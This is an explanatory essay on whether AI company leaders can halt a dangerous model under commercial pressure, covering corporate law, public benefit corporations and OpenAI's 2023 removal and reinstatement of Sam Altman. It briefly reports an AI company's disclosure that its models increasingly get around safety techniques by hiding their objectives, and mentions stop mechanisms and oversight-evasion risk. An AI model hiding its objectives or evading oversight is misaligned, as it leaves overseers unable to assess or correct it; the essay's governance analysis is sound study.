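# Can the leaders of an AI company stop a dangerous system? Corporate stop decisions under commercial pressure

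## What a stop decision is and who in a company can make it

Frontier models are the AI models at or near the highest general capability any developer has reached. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of these companies also warn about their own products. In October 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). If the leaders of such a company judged one of its systems dangerous, could they stop it, and would the stop last?

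A stop decision is a decision by a company's leaders to halt the training, release, internal use or sale of an AI system. What it costs and who resists it depend a good deal on which of these they halt.

### Four things a company can stop

In a training pause, leaders halt a training run, the long computation that produces a model, or halt the testing of a model still in development. Products already on sale keep running, so customers notice nothing and keep paying. The company loses time and still has to pay large bills for the computers it has reserved. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion.

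Holding back a trained model that no customer uses yet also causes delay, and the company forgoes only income it does not yet have. The loss can still feel immediate inside the company. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a chief executive who has promised delivery to customers and reserved the computing capacity for a launch. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter.

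Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model in its own work, often before any public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and will never release some of them. Such systems can automate the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour in an AI company, which helps the leading company extend its lead. Switching off an internal system takes no product away from customers, but it slows the company's own work. According to Nolan, Anthropic disclosed in its filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. Halting internal use could therefore slow the research that might make the model safe enough to switch back on.

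A withdrawal takes away a model or feature that customers already use, and it is the only one of the four that reduces revenue immediately. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $180 million a day across all its products. Withdrawing a single model would cost less than that per day, because some customers would switch to another Claude model.

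OpenAI draws similar distinctions in its own rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists continued development, internal use and deployment separately among the things the company may approve, and commits it not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high. The framework covers internal use only in some cases, where the danger is that a model might get around human oversight. So "the company stopped the model" can refer to development, internal use or release, and a company can cancel a release while its own engineers use the model heavily.

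### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

Anthropic, like many large American companies, is incorporated in Delaware. Shareholders elect the directors, who together form the board. According to the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, the board manages or directs the company's business and hires and fires its executives. The chief executive runs the company from day to day, including its product releases. Shareholders vote on some major transactions, such as mergers, but they do not decide which products the company sells. According to a law-school text, Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, it is at least misleading to call shareholders the company's owners, because only the board can commit the company to a merger agreement.

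The people who appoint others in this chain do not make their decisions for them. At Anthropic, a trust elects a majority of the directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, says in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) that the trustees cannot determine the directors' everyday decisions, and that if they disagree, they have to go through the effort of removing directors. A board has somewhat more power over its chief executive because it can give orders. But if the chief executive refuses, the board can only dismiss them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days.

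The decision to release or hold back a model normally starts well below the board. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The chief executive or a designated alternative makes the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough to release, according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Sharma found that at Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether risk assessments and the resulting release plans are adequate. At both companies, then, the chief executive has the first chance to order a stop while also being responsible for revenue.

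Two legal forms change this. One is a nonprofit parent, which has no shareholders and whose directors owe their duty to its mission. Stokel-Walker reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, holds 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but can appoint and remove all of that company's directors. The other shareholders therefore cannot vote out a board that stops a product.

The other form is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors have a wider duty. Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are PBCs. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, lists its public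 benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider other people's interests only to the extent that doing so advances the shareholders' financial interests, as Glover and Korn (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors*.

Gadinis illustrated the difference to Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if the directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, refusing his offer would have breached their duties, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. If Twitter had been a PBC, the directors might have had to consider more than the price.

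Few people can enforce the wider duty. Under the Delaware Code, directors of a PBC owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Someone whom a dangerous model might harm cannot use this rule to make the directors stop it. The PBC form allows a board to put safety first but leaves that choice to the board. OpenAI has gone further than the statute by agreeing that its directors will consider only the mission when they decide on safety.

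### Why the law usually permits a stop

Directors sometimes have reason to fear that shareholders will sue them over a decision that loses money, because directors have a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the company or, in a nonprofit, for its mission. To act loyally, they must not put their private interests ahead of the company's, and to act carefully, they must inform themselves before deciding and read critically what management gives them.

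American courts rarely ask whether the decision was a good one. Under the business judgment rule, as *The Delaware Way* describes it, a court will not second-guess a board if most of the directors have no conflicting interest and they acted in good faith and with due care, even if the decision turns out to have been unwise. The reasoning is that sensible shareholders want directors to take risks, and directors who could lose their savings over every bad decision would take too few. Courts typically find a breach of the duty of care only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. A company's charter can also exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of care, but not for disloyalty.

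Two old cases in Open Casebook show how far the protection reaches. The directors of American Express gave up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money, with no convincing advantage in return, and a New York court absolved them. The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, approved its sale in 1980 after a twenty-minute oral presentation, and copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held them liable for a lack of care, the only time Delaware courts have done so with disinterested directors. The state's legislature responded by allowing the charter clauses that now shield most directors, and a court today would probably not reach the same result, according to the casebook.

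The Trans Union board got into trouble for how it made its decision, which is mostly reassuring for a board considering a stop decision. A board that reads the test results on a dangerous model, questions the people who ran the tests, and then cancels a lucrative release is legally safe, even if the danger later proves smaller than it looked. In an ordinary corporation, the directors would still need a reason tied to the shareholders' interests, but one is not hard to find. For example, Anthropic warned in its filing, according to Nolan, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, could cover.

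Directors of a PBC have even stronger protection. Under the Delaware Code, they satisfy their duties if a balancing decision is informed and disinterested and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) reports the first court ruling on these directors' duties, issued on July 29, 2026. The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students and was running short of cash. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue that could raise two investment funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%. Holders of more than half the shares objected in writing and demanded a vote, but the company didn't hold one. The judge still dismissed the shareholders' suit.

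Glover and Korn caution against reading too much into the ruling. The shareholders had conceded several important points, and a higher court may still rule differently. The case was also about a financing deal, so it is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a board that gave up revenue for safety. But it would be odd for judges to be stricter with such a board than with one that diluted its shareholders' stakes.

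The same deference covers a board that decides to carry on. Directors who study a warning, weigh it against the revenue and approve the release are as safe from shareholders' suits as directors who cancel it. Corporate law therefore seldom prevents or forces a stop, and practical limits constrain boards more. The law also does not protect directors from being removed after they decide.

### Four tests of a stop, and five sources of pressure

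In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop a system. Institutional control is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide on it. The paper also considers whether a stop would hold if competitors continued. These distinctions provide four tests for any case in which a company's leaders stopped a system or failed to.

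A stop decision has to come from people with the authority to stop the work; a right to recommend a delay or publish a concern is not enough. Sharma proposes that companies write down who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work restarts and who can override it.

Leaders may not have the information they need to make a stop decision. Directors learn about a model largely from the executives who want to release it, and the executives depend on tests that may miss problems. Nolan reports that Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that the company expects its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

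Carrying out a stop on a research system is partly an engineering matter. OpenAI has built a mechanism that halts a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). Such a mechanism cannot stop copies of a model that outsiders have already downloaded.

Leaders who can order a stop may not be able to keep it in place. Sharma suggests that before any launch the board ask its finance chief to model a 90-day delay: which computing bills continue, what the company owes its customers, and what happens to cash and staff pay. If the delay would cause a financial crisis, the board's authority to pause is worth little. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further, calling a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has ever used or tested it.

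Commercial pressure bears hardest on this last test, and it comes from five sources. Customers who have built their work around a model want it back, and the company loses their revenue when it cuts off their access. Investors have paid for fast growth, and they can sell their shares, refuse new money or, where they have the votes, replace the directors. Partners and parent companies may supply the computers, sell the model inside their own products or own the developer outright, so a stop needs their consent or at least their patience. Staff can resign and take their knowledge to a competitor, and many of them own shares that would lose value in a long stop. Rivals can keep building while one company waits. Governments take an interest in that race too, because countries increasingly regard the most capable systems as vital to their security, as Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,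 wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

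## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman in November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and agreed to take him back four days later. The directors were not trying to halt a model, but an order to halt one would have depended on the same power to dismiss him. OpenAI's legal structure was supposed to let the board use that power even if investors objected.

### A nonprofit in charge of a company

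OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that outperforms people at most tasks, benefits all of humanity. Gifts and grants did not cover its research costs, so in 2019 the board added a for-profit partnership that could take investors' money. *Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) describes the resulting structure. Investors and employees accepted a cap on their returns, and any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit. The partnership was the majority owner of a second company, in which Microsoft held 49%.

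The nonprofit controlled both through a small company that it owned outright. This company ran the partnership as its general partner and also managed the second company. The nonprofit's own stake in the second company was at most 50%, but its control came from these management roles. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a seat on the board, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that investors had little recourse for removing its directors.

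The investors had agreed to all this in writing. The second company's operating agreement warned that the company might never make a profit and advised them to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". By late 2023 the business was reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, and probably few investors still viewed their investment that way.

The directors also had wide powers over one another. Under bylaws from January 2016, a majority could add or remove board members, according to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. A WIRED article reposted by AIPressRoom explained that the majority could do so at any time, with or without cause and without notice. They could act by written consent, without holding a meeting. Altman had presented the board's power over him as a safeguard, saying in a June 2023 interview, "The board can fire me, I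 think that's important."

### How four directors became a majority

In November 2023 the board had six members. Three had co-founded OpenAI and worked there: Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three did not work for the company and held no shares in it. They were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University.

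Three more directors had left earlier that year, according to an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation: the investor Reid Hoffman; Shivon Zilis, who now works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Their departures shrank the board from nine members to six and lowered the number of votes needed to remove someone from five to four, so all four directors other than Altman and Brockman had to agree.

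Sutskever gave sworn evidence on 1 October 2025 in a lawsuit that Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He waited because he thought it would be feasible only once most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which the departures brought about.

The majority against Altman might not have lasted. In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. She says Altman then lied to other directors to push her off the board (Hetzner 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Sutskever testified that he thought it strange for a director to publish the paper and that he had at one point supported removing her. The essayist Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued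 that Toner's removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have used to appoint friendly directors and keep control permanently. Altman would have had that majority only if Sutskever had voted with him, and by November Sutskever would not have. Still, the four directors needed every vote, which gave them a reason to act quickly.

### What the directors knew, and from whom

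The directors mostly complained that Altman kept things from them. Toner said in May 2024 that for years he had withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright to the board. She said he had not told the directors about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 or that he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

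Accounts differ on how the directors heard about ChatGPT. Toner said in 2024, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," and she testified to much the same in 2026, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. According to Business Insider's report on that testimony, quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, she found out when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. In both versions, the news did not come from Altman. Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

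Much of the other evidence came from Sutskever. After he described his concerns to the three outside directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He sent the three a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo by disappearing email because he worried about leaks, and he kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to find a way to make the discussions go away. He also sent the board a similar memo about Brockman.

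The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the dossier was about 70 pages long and that Sutskever had compiled it with others. The 70-page count may include the Brockman memo or other people's material, but Sutskever confirmed the 52-page figure under oath.

Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever also wrote that Y Combinator, the startup incubator that Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. He heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. He also did not speak to several of the people whose experiences the memo described. When asked why not, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

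One item in Sutskever's memo directly concerned safety. A deployment safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft was supposed to review new models. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her the legal department did not think a new model needed this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). Sutskever identified the model in his memo as GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, he admitted that he did not know whether it had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against the review. The board therefore had Murati's account of what Altman told her, which Sutskever had not checked with the company's lawyers.

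Murati did not see herself as raising a safety alarm, and testified that her concerns were "completely management related", according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). In September 2022 she had written down her complaints and apparently given them to Altman directly. She wrote that the company's most-cited goal was to reach $100 million in revenue, and that in Altman's view it did not matter how they got there. Commercial pressure was part of what bothered her, but she described it as causing chaos in the company, not as endangering the public.

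The outside directors already had doubts about Altman, and Toner testified that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. McCauley told the court that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). When Musk's lawyer listed Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley as witnesses who had testified that Altman lied to or misled them, Altman said he disagreed with them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

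### From 17 to 22 November

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and named Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call around noon on Friday, five to ten minutes before the dismissal took effect. Brockman learned of it within half an hour.

In its public announcement soon afterwards, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities, but it gave no example. It also said that Brockman would step down as chairman but keep his job. Brockman resigned within hours, and director of research Jakub Pachocki and two other researchers left with him.

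Sutskever testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. By Saturday 18 November the directors were already discussing Altman's return, and by some accounts they agreed in principle to resign but let a deadline pass. That weekend they also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, whose leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He recalled a call on which Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive Dario Amodei, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. According to other reports, Amodei refused to negotiate. The talks ended very quickly. Sutskever opposed the merger, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

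At a meeting after the dismissal, the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that its destruction would be consistent with the mission. Her answer follows from OpenAI's structure. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and a product could be so dangerous that the mission would require closing the company. Sutskever granted that her answer could be right in extreme hypothetical circumstances, but in November 2023 he thought it was definitely wrong.

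On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman came to the office to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati wanted to bring both of them back. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. They repeated in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined the board's ability to supervise the company. Altman texted Murati that night to find out what was going on. At about 2:30 a.m. she told him the board was convinced he had to go. He asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

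Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could legitimise its decision, and did not realise that she could have helped it do so. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner said. Murati testified that she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and feared that the company would fall apart. The directors had taken much of their evidence from Murati and then needed her to stand by it in front of the staff. A board that stopped a model because of an executive's private warning would have the same problem if the executive later stayed silent.

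On Monday 20 November Microsoft hired Altman and Brockman, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. He later testified, according to Ortutay and O'Brien, that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. That left three directors who still supported the decision.

Altman and the board reached a deal on Tuesday 21 November. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not their board seats, and Altman accepted an internal investigation. He replaced Shear, who had replaced Murati, less than a week after the board removed him. OpenAI dates the decision to rehire him to the 21st, and other accounts put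 his return on the 22nd.

### Whether the removal was about safety

A special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023 to investigate Altman's removal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024 but published only a summary. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the board and Altman. It found that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

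WilmerHale criticized the directors for rushing, for not telling key stakeholders in advance, and for not holding a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. These criticisms are hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review process" in the board's announcement, although WilmerHale also concluded that the announcement had described the decision and its reasons accurately. Sutskever agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

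WilmerHale also found that the directors acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The second finding is limited, because a board can have good reason to dismiss a chief executive without being obliged to. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the old board acted in good faith and did not anticipate some of the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

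It is hard to judge from a summary how much weight the review deserves. The committee that commissioned it belonged to a board created by the deal that brought Altman back. Aprill and colleagues presumed that the new members were friendlier to him than the directors who left, but Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. On the main point, the former directors partly agree with WilmerHale. In the days after the dismissal, reports linked it to a research breakthrough called Q*, or to fears that Altman was bringing products to market too fast. Toner has disputed that a technical advance frightened the board, and has said that the board was not trying to slow OpenAI's work.

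The former directors maintain that the breakdown of trust was a safety matter. A week after Altman's return, Toner wrote that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". McCauley testified that the directors had growing doubts about whether they were exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit company, at a time when "the stakes were going to get a lot higher". On this view, the directors did not need to have found a dangerous model before acting, because they had concluded that they might not hear about one if the company developed it.

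Before WilmerHale had finished, Aprill and colleagues similarly argued that if the directors were assessing whether Altman was running the company for its charitable purposes, they were doing what their fiduciary duty required, even if they misjudged him. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, went further as an expert witness for Musk. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But he was giving an opinion about assumed facts, and Sutskever, who had raised the matter in his memo, could not confirm them.

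The two readings are largely compatible. WilmerHale addressed what triggered the dismissal, and nobody has produced a particular model or test result that did. The former directors are explaining why the loss of trust mattered to them. Their point matters more to whether a board can stop a dangerous system, because directors who do not believe what the chief executive tells them about safety reviews cannot make a well-informed decision to stop. The weak part of their case is the public evidence that Altman misled them about safety in particular, which consists mainly of Toner's general statement and Murati's account of one conversation. The directors also seem to have gone straight to dismissal, when they could first have interviewed the witnesses named in Sutskever's memo or asked the safety staff to report to them directly.

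The episode is indirect evidence about stop decisions. Toner and McCauley concluded from it, in The Economist in 2024, that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". The case supports a narrower conclusion, that directors with undisputed legal authority, in a structure that gave investors no vote, could not make one person's dismissal last a week. They had also prepared badly and could show the staff no evidence. A board that halted a model because of alarming test results, and said so publicly, might well find more support, particularly since the staff would keep their chief executive. But if the chief executive opposed the halt, the directors would soon have to choose between giving way and dismissing him.

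### What *Musk v. Altman* did and did not settle

Most of the sworn evidence about the dismissal comes from Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. He asked for $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's charitable arm, and for Altman and Brockman to lose their positions. On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI because it decided that Musk had sued too late.

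That verdict did not settle whether OpenAI's directors were right to dismiss Altman. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, which does not decide whether his allegations were true. Even if he had sued in time, the jury would have been judging whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, not the dismissal. The dismissal came up largely because Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty.

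The testimony is still the best record, but nearly everyone who gave it had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies of their own. Sutskever also still had a financial interest in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children. Schizer estimated that he had earned between $300,000 and $375,000 for his work on the case. Altman could have lost his job. The record is fairly reliable where people on opposite sides agree, for example that the directors acted in haste or that Murati supplied most of the screenshots. Whether Altman lied is still a matter of his word against that of several former colleagues.

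The trial also brought a later rule change to light. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which reports on an analysis by Schizer, dismissing the chief executive has since October 2025 required the votes of two thirds of the commercial company's non-employee directors. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. The new rule makes dismissal harder, but it would not have prevented Altman's removal in 2023, when all three non-employee directors voted against him.

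## How staff, Microsoft and investors reversed the OpenAI board's decision

OpenAI's directors agreed to take Altman back on 21 November 2023 because employees, Microsoft and the other investors could each withhold something the company needed, and because Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave much more credible. The directors still had all their legal powers. No court had ruled against them, and no investor could vote to remove them.

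### The employees' letter

In their letter to the board on Monday 20 November, the employees attacked the directors' conduct, writing that the process had "jeopardized all of this work and undermined our mission and company", as Field reports. According to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, they also wrote that OpenAI's executives had asked the directors to resign in favour of "a qualified board" and had worked around the clock for a compromise. The directors had instead replaced Murati as interim chief executive within two days.

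According to the demands reproduced by MoneyCentral, the current directors had to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then all resign. Otherwise, the signatories "may choose to resign" and join a new Microsoft subsidiary led by Altman and Brockman, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. In the next sentence they wrote that they would take this step "imminently", but the words "may choose to resign" let people sign without having decided to leave.

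The number of signatures rose quickly. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 from a staff of more than 700, and Tech Monitor reported 505. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other reports put the final number at 738 or 745.

Murati signed the letter first. Besides fearing a collapse, she objected that the board had not followed a process people could trust, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). The night before, she had told Altman that sending the letter "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want his "hand on agi". Early on Monday she was more hopeful, texting Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology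 officer, that they were close to getting the board to resign. She also told him that Sutskever had signed.

Later that morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support, so that OpenAI would not lose researchers "to Demis or Elon" (Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Musk). She was trying to keep individual employees from leaving while also threatening the board with a mass departure. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had contributed to the dismissal. Employees who saw her name at the top of the list probably did not know that much of the board's evidence had come from her.

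Sutskever told the court that his reversal was "a Hail Mary", a last desperate attempt to save the company (Piedmont Exedra, 2026). His vested shares were worth about $4 billion at the time, according to *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026). In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says that during that weekend he was not worried about losing them. He had owned the same shares when he voted to dismiss Altman, which is some evidence that money did not determine his decisions. But he had not expected the staff to object, so he may not have realized on Friday that the vote put his shares at risk.

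The motives of the other 745 or so who signed are less clear, because nobody seems to have surveyed them. Many were loyal to Altman and posted hearts in reply to his messages over the weekend. Others feared the company would collapse. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported that Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman "there will be no OpenAI left to govern". The board had also given employees no example of what Altman had done wrong, so they had little reason to take its side.

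Social pressure probably added signatures too. Toner said in 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. By Monday evening only 23 people had not signed, and anyone still holding out would have expected to work for Altman again, at OpenAI or Microsoft. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what employees believed than the first few hundred.

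### What the share sale was worth to employees

Employees of a private company cannot sell their shares on a stock exchange, so they usually have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff or early investors sell to a buyer at a set price. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI was already negotiating one in October 2023 at a valuation of $86 billion. A group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital planned to buy up to $1 billion of shares, and possibly more, according to The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*.

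If the buyers had spent exactly $1 billion, split equally among the 770 employees, each would have received about $1.3 million before tax. Other investors could also sell in the offer, and if they had supplied a quarter of the shares, the average would have fallen to about $970,000. The actual payments would have been very unequal, because early employees held far more shares than recent ones.

The shares that employees would have kept were worth much more. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire the team, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, texted Altman and Nadella that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's shares, according to Heath. The lower figure averages about $32 million per employee, though a typical employee had less because a few very large holdings raise the average. A $1 billion sale would have turned only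 about 4% of the staff's holdings into cash. Financially, employees had more to lose from the company's collapse than from the loss of the sale.

The sale did depend on the outcome, though. Plans for it resumed as soon as Altman returned, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported its completion in February, after a delay that followed the dismissal. Money probably made many employees more willing to sign. The letter doesn't show how many, because an employee who cared only about OpenAI's mission and thought the company was about to fail would also have signed.

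### How Microsoft made the threat believable

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI: $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that an internal memo from January 2023 set a target return of $92 billion. Microsoft had also built OpenAI's supercomputers and had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected its sales of the technology.

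Microsoft's rights to the technology mattered more in the crisis. According to a filing by Musk's lawyers, quoted by Heath, the 2023 agreement let Microsoft use everything OpenAI had developed before the agreement or would develop during it, except AGI, and place up to 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI. If OpenAI had closed, Microsoft could have kept selling products based on the existing models.

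Nadella said as much in a podcast interview during the crisis, when he described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". He later explained in court that "below" meant computing, "around" meant the interface that connects other companies' software to the models, and "above" meant products such as Microsoft's Copilot assistant (Field and Lopatto, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). He said he had been reassuring people who asked whether everything would crumble if OpenAI disappeared. Zilis, the former director, took the remark to mean complete control and called it "terrifying". Nadella's explanation is plausible, but it would not have comforted a board that hoped to stop a system by letting OpenAI close.

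Microsoft did not have the researchers who could build the next models. Nadella testified that he had no warning of the dismissal and could not get clear answers about it from the directors. "It was amateur city, as far as I was concerned," he said, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. "I just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band," he told the jury. He worried that employees would leave in large numbers, and he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a competitor or joining one.

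By Saturday, the day after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files* reports that Nadella sent Altman a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, saying that the papers were ready to file when the state office opened on Monday and that Microsoft would "support Sam in whatever way is needed". So Altman knew for most of the weekend that he had somewhere else to go. On Sunday he texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement D'Angelo was trying to get the board to accept, and had told D'Angelo they needed to start preparing for "plan b".

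Without Microsoft's offer, employees who resigned together would have had to find new jobs, probably at several different companies, and their OpenAI shares would have lost most of their value. The directors could have expected many signatories to reconsider. Employees who accepted the offer would keep the same colleagues, the same chief executive and the same kind of computers. Microsoft also said it would match their pay and was privately working out what it would cost to replace their shares, so they would have lost little by leaving.

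The offer also solved a coordination problem. An employee deciding whether to quit has to guess what everyone else will do, because resigning alone achieves nothing and staying is a bad option if most of the staff leave. Since Microsoft had a place for everyone, employees could plan to leave together without anyone having to go first.

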